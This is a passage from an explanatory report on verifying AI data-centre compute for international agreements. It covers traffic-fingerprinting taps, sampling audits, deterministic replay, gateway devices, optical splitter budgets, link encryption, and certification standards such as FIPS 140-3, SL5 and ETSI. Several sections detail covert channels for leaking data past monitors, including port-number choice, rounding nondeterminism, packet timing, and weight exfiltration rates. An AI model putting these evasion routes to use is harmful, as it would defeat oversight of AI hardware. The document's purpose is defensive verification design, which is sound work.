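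The experimenters' first priority for future work is to repeat the experiment on better hardware, and their second is to try to defeat the monitor. The opposite order seems more useful. Faster GPUs and links won't shrink a gradient list, but trying to defeat the monitor with a compressed exchange, sent slowly enough to stay below both alerts, could show that the proposed limit is too high.

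## Network taps: recording traffic with equipment both sides can check

Even an accurate byte count shows only how much data moved, not what it was for. A network tap copies the traffic, and the verifier can supply the equipment. But companies would not willingly let a rival government record this traffic, because it contains customers' messages and sometimes the model's parameters.

The proposed solution is to give the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic. Naci Cankaya, who blogs as nacicankaya, wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed work on this idea, so the main designs and cost estimates are not independent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete design for a tap.

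### From a declaration to a replay

Suppose a company declares that a data centre only serves an approved model. Checking this would take five steps:

1. The prover declares which models, code and data the cluster uses.
2. Taps on the cluster's links copy the traffic, divide it into groups of packets and compute a hash of each group. A separate fibre carries the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover stores the original data, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which requests and answers.
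4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
5. The prover sends the data to a secure cluster that both sides monitor. This cluster checks that the data produce the recorded hashes, runs the declared computation again and compares the results. The verifier learns only the outcome.

Once the verifier has the hash, the prover can't replace a forbidden request with a harmless one, because nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

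The verifier also needs the time of each hash to know when the hardware was busy. In nacicankaya's April 2026 design, the taps add timestamps. Cankaya's later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, removes them because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives.

They also have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens, with each token in its own packet. If the answers leave one after the other, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge, the prover must supply both prompts and know exactly where the group ended. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each challenge. With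 one hash for a month's traffic, a single challenge would require repeating the whole month's computation.

Very small groups would be unsafe for the prover. If each hash covered a message with one token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could compute at most 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If each token in a message has 1,000 plausible values, the chip could try every message of *n* tokens as long as

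1,000ⁿ ≤ 5.2 × 10²⁰, or *n* ≤ 6.9

They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

The prover has to store a lot of data, but the cost seems manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second at 200 bytes per token, would generate 40 GB per second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate leaves out servers, spare copies and electricity, but most of the 200 bytes is packaging that the prover could reconstruct later, so the real volume could be far smaller.

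### How many records to check

The verifier can't replay everything, but a small random sample is enough to find moderately frequent cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For a false-record rate of 0.1% and 3,200 checks, this gives

*P* = 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

With 300 checks, the verifier would find a rate of 1% about 95% of the time, but a rate of 0.1% only 26% of the time.

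The required number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. This keeps the auditing workload small, but the amount of cheating that can go undetected grows with the cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the records could represent the work of 100 GPUs. A cheater who falsified only one record in a million would have a 99.7% chance of escaping detection in 3,200 checks.

The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If the secure cluster recognised only half of the false records it checked, the probability of detection in the example would fall from 96% to 80%. Even at 96%, repeated audits help: someone who kept cheating at the 0.1% rate would escape two independent audits only about once in 600 attempts. Cankaya therefore expects sampling to deter a state that wants to cheat undetected, since it would have to escape every audit.

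### Repeating a computation exactly

Running a model twice on the same input can produce different answers. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and a tiny difference can change the next token. The verifier then can't easily tell a rounding error from a false record.

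If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can use them to hide messages in the model's answers. From earlier research on replay, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer, but it is by far the largest hidden channel they identify.

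Cankaya's remedy is to record everything that affects rounding: the type of GPU, the exact parameters, the way the work was divided, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running, so the prover would log one extra number at each step. The secure cluster could then reproduce the original order of additions, either on the same type of GPU or in a simulation. Cankaya has demonstrated such a simulation for a 4-billion-parameter model, but hasn't yet made it efficient.

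Using the same type of GPU means relying on the prover's own technology to catch the prover's lies, which Cankaya concedes is doubtful in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The working paper proposes withholding the recorded answer from the GPUs. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts would give them only the inputs and compare their results with the recorded answer, so a compromised GPU couldn't fake a match by copying it.

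In the working paper, the secure cluster consists of three separate sets of computers inside the prover's data centre, with no connection to other networks. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one set. All three sets receive the same data, and no result leaves the cluster until they agree.

A failed check doesn't show its cause, because a software fault, a random memory error and an attempt to cheat can all produce the same mismatch. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but if the verifier excused them all, a cheater could blame violations on technical faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches. The content of those investigations is still an open question, and partly a political one.

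### The Secure Gateway Device

A tap has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic and stop the verifier from receiving anything except hashes. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to do both.

In this design, a tap sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. Internet traffic usually arrives encrypted with TLS, the standard protection for web connections. A gateway inside the building removes this encryption, and the tap sits just behind the gateway, where the traffic is readable. A large site would need many taps, perhaps one for each pod.

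The device first cleans the packet headers, because a sender could hide information in fields whose values it can choose freely. One such field is the port number, which helps identify a connection. A computer opening a connection typically chooses from 28,232 port numbers, so each choice could carry log₂(28,232) ≈ 14.8 bits of hidden information. At 1,000 connections per second, a sender could leak almost 15 kilobits per second. The hashes wouldn't expose the leak because they cover only the packets' contents.

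The device replaces each such port number with a random one and keeps a table so that replies reach the right connection. It treats other free fields similarly. Since the gaps between packets could also carry a message, the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send hidden messages, so both sides take part in choosing them. The prover picks a number *a* and the verifier picks *b*. Each first sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers, and the device uses

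*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

Neither side can control *r*, because each had to choose its number before learning the other's. The two sides prepare long lists of these values in advance so that packets aren't delayed.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, so the prover can't trust it. It could be designed to hide stolen data in its output. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit sent to the verifier. Since the prover has the original traffic, it can compute the same hashes and compare them. The prover also controls a relay that sends the hashes on at set times, which stops the processor from signalling through timing or subtle changes in the light. A second splitter, after the relay, lets the verifier check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes.

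This way, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Both have to trust the splitters, but those are much easier to inspect than chips. The simplest kind is two glass fibres with their cores fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya cites researchers who created a malicious circuit in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any parts or altering the layout. The gateway therefore avoids the hardest problem facing FlexHEG, which needs a processor that rival states both trust.

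The device forwards traffic as well as recording it, so a compromised device could also change messages. nacicankaya suggests that the prover install splitters before and after the device to detect such changes.

The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden computation from leaving, not to prevent the computation from running. It places no limit on hidden messages coming in, since users can write anything they like. All outgoing data also has to pass through it, so both sides would need to guard against secret cables and radio transmitters. Unintended radio signals from the computers are a smaller worry. The fastest laboratory example nacicankaya found sent about 1,000 bits per second over three metres, and jamming could suppress such signals.

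### Front-end, storage and accelerator links

nacicankaya compares several places for taps in a cluster made up of units of 256 H100s, each unit costing about $12 million. The costs in this table are nacicankaya's own estimates. They cover parts but not the physical security needed to prevent anyone from bypassing the taps.

| Links | What the taps record | Feasible coverage | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
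|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Prompts, answers and administrators' commands | All traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | Loading of models and data, saving of checkpoints | All traffic, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between pods | Mainly gradients | Random samples | About 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a pod | Activations and other intermediate results | Random samples | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | The same, at much higher volume | None without the vendor's help | No estimate |

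The front end is cheap to tap because so little data crosses it. For 200,000 GPUs answering users in text, nacicankaya estimates about 600 Gb/s, then allows for 100 times as much. Handling it would take about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and 300 optical transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light:

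150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about this many GPUs, cost an estimated $9.3 billion, so the parts would add about 0.01%. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, front-end taps would still be cheap. However, nacicankaya had no measurements of what actually enters and leaves an AI data centre. A site that trained a model jointly with another site would send gradients over its front end and could far exceed the estimate.

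Storage traffic comes in bursts, so several units can share the processors that hash it. nacicankaya's list of parts adds up to $35,000–$60,000 per unit, which matches the 0.3–0.5% in the table. New transceivers, where the network needs them, would add about $40,000 and raise the total to 0.6–0.8%. An appendix gives 0.6–0.75% before the new transceivers, but its list of parts doesn't support that figure.

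Links between pods carry too much data to record in full. A unit's 256 links can together carry 204.8 Tb/s, counting both directions. nacicankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a single FPGA. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 Gb/s. The parts would cost about $25,000 per unit.

Such a small sample can still be useful because a gradient is practically unique to the data and model that produced it. The prover can't predict which link the switch will pick, and a training run spread over many pods exchanges gradients repeatedly. The prover would label each transfer with its job and training step, and the secure cluster would repeat that part of the run. But nobody could store all these gradients for later challenges, so the tap might have to keep the samples. That would make it a more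 tempting target than a tap that keeps only hashes.

Taps at other points in the cluster are needed because front-end taps may miss hidden channels. Perfect front-end taps would be enough on their own, since the results of any hidden work must eventually leave the building. Storage taps, for instance, could expose an undeclared model as it loads, and taps between pods could expose undeclared training while it is under way.

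The limited supply of optical switches is another reason to start at the front end. The taps between pods need one switch per 256 GPUs. Covering the equivalent of 15 million H100s, roughly the world's stock when nacicankaya wrote, would take about 58,600 switches, and covering the 100 million expected by 2027 would take about 390,000. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 switches in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make just over 50,000 a year by 2029. nacicankaya therefore proposes installing front-end taps first, storage taps over the following months or year, and taps on accelerator links over several years.

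### How much light a splitter takes

A splitter adds no measurable delay and needs no power, but it takes light away from the working link. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which losses along a link simply add up and 3 dB means losing half the light. A 90/10 splitter sends 90% of the light to its destination and 10% to the monitor. The split alone costs the working link

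−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 dB

Imperfections in the splitter can add 0.2 dB of loss, and the two joints that attach it to the fibre another 0.1 dB, bringing the total to 0.76 dB.

Whether a link can tolerate the loss from a tap depends on its other losses. A common type of 400 Gb/s link, called DR4, can become unreliable after losing as little as 2.7 dB, depending on the quality of its connectors. NVIDIA's reference design has four connections along each link, which lose about 0.35 dB each, and 100 metres of fibre add 0.04 dB. Without a tap, that leaves a margin of 1.26 dB.

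| | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the split alone | 0.46 dB | 0.22 dB |
| Loss including imperfections and joints | 0.76 dB | 0.52 dB |
| Margin left on the example link | 0.50 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Signal reaching the monitor | −10 to −7 dBm | −13 to −10 dBm |

nacicankaya treats a remaining margin of at least 1.5 dB as feasible, 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal, and anything less as infeasible. On that scale, the 90/10 splitter in this example is at the very bottom of the marginal range. With two connections instead of four, the margin would rise to 1.2 dB. nacicankaya's own summary is more favourable and rates both splitters as feasible on links between pods.

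Adding a splitter may cause the weakest links to fail even if the average link still works well. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that received signal strength varies widely, and nacicankaya expects that a loss of even 0.5 dB would measurably raise the failure rate across a large cluster. This matters because a brief fault on one link can interrupt the whole training job.

The 95/5 splitter takes less light from the working link but also gives the monitor less. The table lists the monitor's signal in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. At the signalling speed of today's 400 Gb/s links, a good laboratory receiver needs about −9.7 dBm. It could read the output of most 90/10 splitters but not of 95/5 splitters. Reading those would require a more sensitive type of detector, already used in long-distance links. At twice that speed, the best published receiver of the ordinary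 type needs −4.8 dBm, so neither splitter would supply enough light without an amplifier.

Some fibre links are even harder to tap. Short links often use multimode fibre, which is cheaper but has little optical power margin and no suitable amplifiers. An operator could install single-mode fibre instead, which would cost an estimated 0.1% of the data centre's cost if specified at purchase or 1% if added later. Google's newer TPU pods send light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength, and their optical switches use up much of the margin.

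### Copper links and the vendor's cooperation

Copying a copper signal takes active electronics designed for that type of link. On the fastest current copper links, the signal can lose up to 45 dB, so as little as about 1/30,000 of its power may arrive. nacicankaya describes two ways to get a copy, and both depend on a manufacturer.

One way to copy the traffic is to change the NVLink switch. Data inside the switch are already in clean digital form, so a small extra circuit could copy a sample to a monitoring port without delaying the traffic. Only NVIDIA could add this circuit, because it owns the design. Another way is to insert a retimer, which already reconstructs the bits. Several companies make retimers, so a verifier would depend less on NVIDIA. However, standard retimers don't provide a copy of the data, and they add about 60 nanoseconds of delay per pass. nacicankaya expects either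 method to take at least a year to reach production.

Optical splitters will miss more traffic as copper connects more chips. nacicankaya thinks a single rack of a planned NVIDIA system with 576 GPUs could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. The gradients would travel only over copper, so taps on the front end and storage would have to detect the training run from the data entering and leaving the rack.

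If the Optical Compute Interconnect agreement of 2026 leads manufacturers to replace copper with fibre on their scale-up links, inspectors could in principle use splitters there too. The links would also need spare margin for a splitter, a way to separate the two directions and a place where an inspector could reach the fibre. A manufacturer could provide for all this fairly cheaply during design. Adding it to finished equipment would be harder, especially where the transceiver is built into the chip package and can't be swapped for another model. Encryption could also make the copied light useless to an inspector.

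### Encrypted links and outside inspection

Link encryption prevents both spies and inspectors from reading the traffic. At the front end, this is often a minor problem for inspectors, because TLS usually ends before the traffic reaches the tap. Inside the data centre, the severity of the problem depends on the equipment. According to nacicankaya, Google's TPUs and the accelerators from Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between chips in April 2026. NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting traffic throughout its systems, including NVLink.

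If the operator holds the keys, a tap can hash the encrypted packets, and the prover can release the old keys to the secure cluster later. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the prover could choose keys that contain a hidden message. They suggest generating keys jointly, in the same way as the random port numbers. But the method they describe for port numbers would also reveal the keys to the verifier, which would be safe only if the verifier never received the encrypted traffic.

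If the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, the prover has none to release. nacicankaya discusses three ways around this:

- **Leave the tapped links unencrypted.** Inspection becomes simple, but customers lose their protection against a dishonest operator.
- **Put an active tap in the middle.** The tap decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the other side. This adds complexity and probably delay, and the tap becomes another device that handles readable data.
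- **Check the rules inside the trusted execution environment.** The data stay private, but both sides have to trust the chip maker.

nacicankaya prefers taps on unencrypted links, arguing that they can protect customers too, because an operator who sent stolen data out of the building would leave a record. That protection is weaker than encryption. The record would expose a theft only after the fact, and only if someone checked the right part of it. An employee could also read a customer's data on site without sending anything out.

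The tap protocol's storage requirement also conflicts with how privacy-focused AI services work. nacicankaya notes that these services protect customers by keeping no logs and erasing messages immediately. Under the protocol, they would have to keep messages for as long as the verifier might ask for them, so a service that promised immediate deletion would have to break its promise or fail the audit. Shorter retention would reduce the risk to customers, but it would also give up one of the protocol's advantages, the ability to re-examine old records with better software.

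### From drawings to working taps

Most of the parts for a network tap that both sides can check already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt, where regulators need complete records and some traders have reason to hide what they do. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to clean headers and disrupt timing signals on 100 Gb/s links. In both cases, however, one party controls the equipment and trusts it, whereas a tap for an AI agreement has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other.

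Nobody seems to have published results from a complete tap of this kind on an AI cluster. Cankaya and colleagues tested their header cleaning only in a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 Mb/s, or about 1/2,500 the speed of a single 100 Gb/s link. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built header cleaning directly into FPGA circuits, a design that would leave attackers less software to exploit. Nobody has measured how much information could escape through the remaining hidden channels in a real data centre.

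Amodo Design, the firm that prototyped the bandwidth limiter, has published a technical assessment that compares the signal margin, reliability and delay of different ways to tap a link. Cankaya reports that Amodo is now studying whether optical splitters work at the speeds used in AI clusters. The result will largely determine whether tapping storage and accelerator links is practical or inspectors should concentrate on the front end.

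Cankaya and colleagues think one server answering requests, one gateway device and one verification server would be enough for a first demonstration of the gateway. They expect development to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration could test whether the hashes match and whether an attacker can get a message past the device. It would reveal little about splitters on accelerator links. Those need a separate test on many links over a long period, because a small loss of light may show up only as more frequent faults.

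## Writing the requirements in stages, with a test for each

Anyone drafting security requirements for the links in a training cluster can borrow from existing schemes. The US government certifies encryption products, researchers have defined security levels for AI models, and a European standards body published requirements for AI computing platforms in 2026. None of these schemes includes a full test of the links in an installed cluster.

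### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is a standard from the US agency NIST. It applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys, and lists eleven areas of requirements, including physical security, firmware, self-tests and key handling. It is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has four levels. Roughly, Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly, Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, Level 3 requires the module to erase its keys if someone opens it, and Level 4 extends this protection to attacks from any direction and to extreme temperatures and voltages.

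A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to test its module. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* uses a list that pairs what the tester must do with the evidence the manufacturer must supply. A joint US and Canadian programme then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate, which NIST keeps on its active list for five years.

FIPS 140-3 validation shows that a module can encrypt data properly, but it doesn't require anyone to install the module on a link or turn it on. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules in Process List* contained 182 modules under review, including MACsec routers and switches from Cisco and HPE Juniper. None of the 174 visible entries came from NVIDIA or AMD. The other eight entries were hidden, and the list omits modules that already have certificates, so the companies' absence doesn't prove that their accelerators lack certified encryption.

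The programme is known for its delays. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, it had certified only 19 modules under the new standard by February 2024, two years after it began accepting them. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted about 15 staff, 236 modules in process in September 2025, and seven new certificates in August and September. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years.

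The queue has since shortened. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 295 entries in late June, and by November there were 182. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. By November, reviewers had examined it and were resolving comments. One SK hynix storage drive had been waiting since August 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee, so the government may not have caused that delay.

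### Security levels for AI models

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer wants to stop. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 most of their top-priority operations. The summary of Level 4 lists confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the model. Level 5 adds a completely isolated network and routine inspections of devices. Neither summary has a separate item on links between accelerators.

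RAND calls its security levels "a rough tool" for matching security measures to likely results, and it doesn't offer a certificate for meeting them. In 2024, it considered Level 5 impossible to achieve.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has begun to turn Level 5 into a standard. Its March 2026 draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is much more specific about links. Accelerators that handle a protected model must authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host computer, and must encrypt all traffic between chips. Hardware must also limit the data leaving the group of machines that holds the model. Links between facilities need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each with a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 3 or higher. The draft doesn't require that certificate for links between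 accelerators.

The company largely oversees its own compliance, and its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Before accepting accelerators, the company must test memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks on a sample of them. The draft requires link encryption elsewhere but does not list it among the functions to test.

### ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

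*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers data centres and smaller local installations. It uses "shall" only for requirements and "should" only for recommendations.

ETSI requires a platform to protect AI data entering or leaving it, and to exchange that data only with authenticated parties. It only recommends protecting the connection between processor and accelerator, and the designer may use isolation instead of encryption. No clause deals specifically with links between accelerators. Since ETSI allows a platform to be one server or a whole cluster, an operator could argue that gradients moving between racks never leave the platform, so the rule on incoming and outgoing data doesn't apply to them.

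Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* quotes the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, calling the requirements "concrete and actionable", but they are less so on proving compliance. An annex has a table for suppliers to record which provisions they support, but ETSI took it from a standard for consumer devices, so it includes rows on default passwords and deleting user data. ETSI also describes the platform's internal connection points, including the one between processor and accelerator, as "not testable" and treats them as advisory. A document on assessing conformity with a related ETSI standard, for AI models and systems, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov.

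### An illustrative specification: inventory and identity

The four-stage specification below is an illustration with example numbers, and no standards body has adopted it. It assumes a cluster of 16 racks with 72 accelerators each and 5,000 cables between the racks, which gives 10,000 ports to check. Each stage depends on the previous one, because encryption and traffic counts reveal little about a cluster whose devices and cables are unknown.

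**Stage 1: inventory of links and device identity**

| Clause | Test | Pass criterion | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator lists every accelerator, network card, switch and retimer, with its serial number, public key and location. | An inspector picks 300 devices from the list and finds them on site, then picks 300 on site and finds them on the list. | Every mismatch has a dated repair record. | Signed list, photographs, method of random selection |
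| Each device proves its identity. | A tester sends every device a fresh random number to sign. | Every signature matches the listed key. | Signed replies |
| The list gives both ends of every cable that leaves a rack. | A tester secretly adds two unlisted cables, one live and one inactive. The inspector then checks every port. | The switches report the live cable within an hour, and the inspector finds both. | Port reports, seal numbers |

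Checking 300 entries would usually turn up an error in a list where 1% of entries are wrong, as with the records from network taps. Sampling is much less useful for cables, because a single hidden one can matter. An inspector who checked 300 of the 5,000 cables would have a 6% chance of finding a particular one. An 800 Gb/s cable carries 100 GB per second in each direction, so it could move the 72 GB of gradients from the two-rack example in 0.72 seconds. That is much slower than the normal 5 milliseconds, but still quite usable for training.

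The inspector therefore has to check every port. At ten seconds each, 10,000 ports take about 28 hours. Numbered plugs in unused ports would make later visits faster. An NVL72 rack contains thousands of copper cables, too many to check one by one. The inspector would have to rely on the manufacturer's description, seal the rack and check that no unlisted cable leaves it.

Most of this stage works with current hardware. Devices without identity keys, which may include older switches and retimers, would need seals and serial-number checks instead.

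### Encrypted links and signed firmware

**Stage 2: encrypted and authenticated links with signed firmware**

| Clause | Test | Pass criterion | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two devices open a link only if each finds the other's key on the signed list. | A tester connects a device with a forged certificate, one with an expired certificate, and a genuine device that isn't on the list. | All three links stay closed, and the devices log each attempt. | Logs, serial numbers of the test devices |
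| Devices encrypt all data between accelerators and reject altered or replayed packets. | A tester searches the link for a known pattern, alters 1,000 packets and replays 1,000 recorded ones. | The pattern is unreadable, and the receiver rejects and counts all 2,000 packets. | Packet recordings, error counts |
| Devices start only approved firmware. | A tester tries unsigned firmware, an altered settings file and an old version with a known flaw. | The device refuses all three and reports the attempts. | Signed start-up reports |

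The wrong-certificate test includes a genuine device because ordinary authentication would accept a chip from the right manufacturer with a valid certificate, even if it belonged to another cluster.

If a receiver rejects all 1,000 replayed packets in a test, and any failures would occur at random, the test shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 get through. This is because a receiver that wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of replayed packets has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of showing no failure in 1,000 attempts, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. In practice, such faults usually depend on particular conditions, as the flaws in PCIe's encryption did, so even a million repetitions of the same replay could miss them. The tester should therefore divide the replays among a normal session, a change of key, a restart and a reconnection.

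The clause must also cover data sent indirectly through the host processor, or an operator could encrypt the direct link and leave the indirect path unencrypted. The hardware exists for parts of this route. An independent laboratory can inject packets into an Ethernet link, but would need NVIDIA's help to do so on NVLink's copper connections.

### Traffic counters that reveal missing records

**Stage 3: tamper-evident traffic counters in a common format**

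| Clause | Test | Pass criterion | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every port between racks records its running total of bytes sent and received once a minute. | A tester sends 1 TB over a chosen link. | Both ends report 1 TB plus the known packet overhead, to within 0.1%. | Counter records from both ends |
| The device signs each record and links it to the one before. | A tester deletes one record, changes another and restarts a device. | The checking program finds the gap and the change, and the device signs a record of the restart. | Full chain of records, results of the check |

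A common format would specify the port, the direction, the unit, the time and a serial number for each record. It would also include a hash that connects the records. If *r*ᵢ is the current record and *h*ᵢ₋₁ the previous hash, the device computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

and signs the result. Someone who deletes or changes a record breaks every later link in the chain. The operator would give the verifier the latest hash once an hour, so that nobody could later replace the whole history with a different one. ETSI describes a similar use of hashes to protect the content and order of logs from AI applications, though it only recommends protecting logs against later changes.

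The amount of data is small. At 200 bytes per record, 10,000 ports would produce

10,000 × 1,440 × 200 bytes = 2.88 GB

a day, or about 1 TB a year.

The rule also has to cover missing records. A running total normally shows how much data moved during a gap. If the device has lost the total as well, the verifier could assume the link ran at full speed, which is 6 TB a minute in each direction for an 800 Gb/s link. An operator with a strict traffic allowance would then have good reason to prevent gaps.

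Comparing the counters at both ends of a link makes cheating harder, since an operator would have to falsify two devices in the same way. But an unlisted port still has no counter, and firmware that counts wrongly will sign the wrong number. This stage needs network cards and switches that sign their own counters, and buyers can't assume that current products do this. Some devices with protected keys might be able to add it through a firmware update, while others would need new hardware.

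### Limits and taps that an outsider can check

**Stage 4: externally checkable limits or taps**

| Clause | Test | Pass criterion | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limiter caps the total traffic that leaves each pod. | A tester sends as much as possible through every port for an hour, in one large stream and then in thousands of small ones. | The total never exceeds the allowance. | Traffic recording, signed totals |
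| Only the operator and the verifier together can change the limit. | An administrator tries to raise it alone, restarts the limiter and cuts its power. | The limit stays the same, and the link closes when the power fails. | Record of approvals and attempts |
| If the parties choose a tap instead, it sends hashes of all traffic on the link. | A tester sends known messages, then disconnects the tap for a minute. | The hashes match the messages, and both sides detect the gap. | Hashes, alarm records |

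The allowance needs a formula because real traffic comes in bursts. With a long-term limit *L* and a burst allowance *b*, the data *D* that leave during any period *t* must satisfy

*D* ≤ *b* + *Lt*

With a limit of 1 MB/s and a burst allowance of 100 MB, the pod could send at most 3.7 GB in an hour. The formula applies to every period, so an operator can't use the burst allowance repeatedly.

The right limit depends on what the rule should prevent. At 1 MB/s, a one-terabyte model could leave the pod in under 12 days, so a limit that slows training may do little to prevent theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves the number to each company, which should base it on the size of its model. Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

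Making this stage compulsory now would be premature because limiters and taps that a suspicious outsider could accept are still prototypes or designs. A pilot on one pod would be a sensible start.

### Certified products and installed clusters

A product certificate describes a sample of a particular version. NIST lists Cisco's 8800 routers twice, once with MACsec link encryption and once without, so a buyer who asked only for a "certified 8800" could receive a router without it. Even with the right model, the operator could leave encryption off, install firmware that the laboratory never tested, or run a cable around the router. PCI-SIG's compliance workshops have the same limitation, and an Ultra Ethernet profile doesn't establish whether a card encrypts its traffic.

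Installation checks fill part of this gap. A tester would compare the equipment with the inventory and repeat the wrong-certificate and replay tests on a sample of links. This must happen before the first training job, because injecting bad packets could disrupt real work. Afterwards, attestation can take over without stopping the job.

Installed systems also change. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be disconnected from the internet accidentally communicated with it about 300 times a year. Training clusters need constant repairs, and a technician in a hurry could easily connect the wrong cable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

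The timing of inspections matters too. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training took under two months, so a similar run could fit between two announced quarterly visits. If four surprise inspections a year fall at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given 60-day period is

1 − exp(−4 × 60/365) ≈ 0.48

With twelve inspections a year, it rises to 0.86. Both figures assume that an inspector who arrives during a violation will recognise it. Frequent full inspections would be expensive, which is a good reason to add the counters from stage 3, since they would provide evidence for the days when no inspector is present.

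### Who could require compliance

Buyers can act first because they need no new law. NVIDIA already sets terms for the cloud providers it works with. Its *Security and Identity Management* requires encryption and mutual authentication for all traffic within, into and out of the data centre. It also requires secure boot and an independent SOC 2 audit, but accepts a Type 1 report, which covers the design of a company's controls on one date, not how well they work over time.

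NVIDIA gives mutual TLS as an example of acceptable encryption, but mutual TLS normally runs in software. Gradients usually travel by RDMA, which bypasses that software, so a provider would need encryption in the network card. The wording also leaves unclear whether "all" traffic includes NVLink. A large customer could clear this up in a contract by naming the links and adding the tests from stages 1 and 2.

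FIPS 140-3 gets much of its force from government purchasing, since manufacturers need certificates to sell encryption products to US federal agencies. A government that buys AI computing could set a similar condition for accelerator links. It would have little leverage over developers that build their own clusters and don't sell to it.

Industry consortia could require encryption in every product that uses their name, and publish the test software. They know the technology best, but their members include the companies that would have to pass the tests. They also have no authority over how a customer connects the products.

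A state that requires audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, can regulate the developer directly. The law could require the auditor to check whether the developer's claims about its cluster are true. It wouldn't need to specify encryption methods and could leave the tests to a technical standard. Without such a standard, an auditor might only confirm that the company has a written security policy. A state would also struggle to inspect equipment in another state or country.

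The EU has a broader legal basis in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't prescribe how to secure accelerator links. European standards could supply that detail, but ETSI's current text would first need binding clauses on those links and a usable assessment method.

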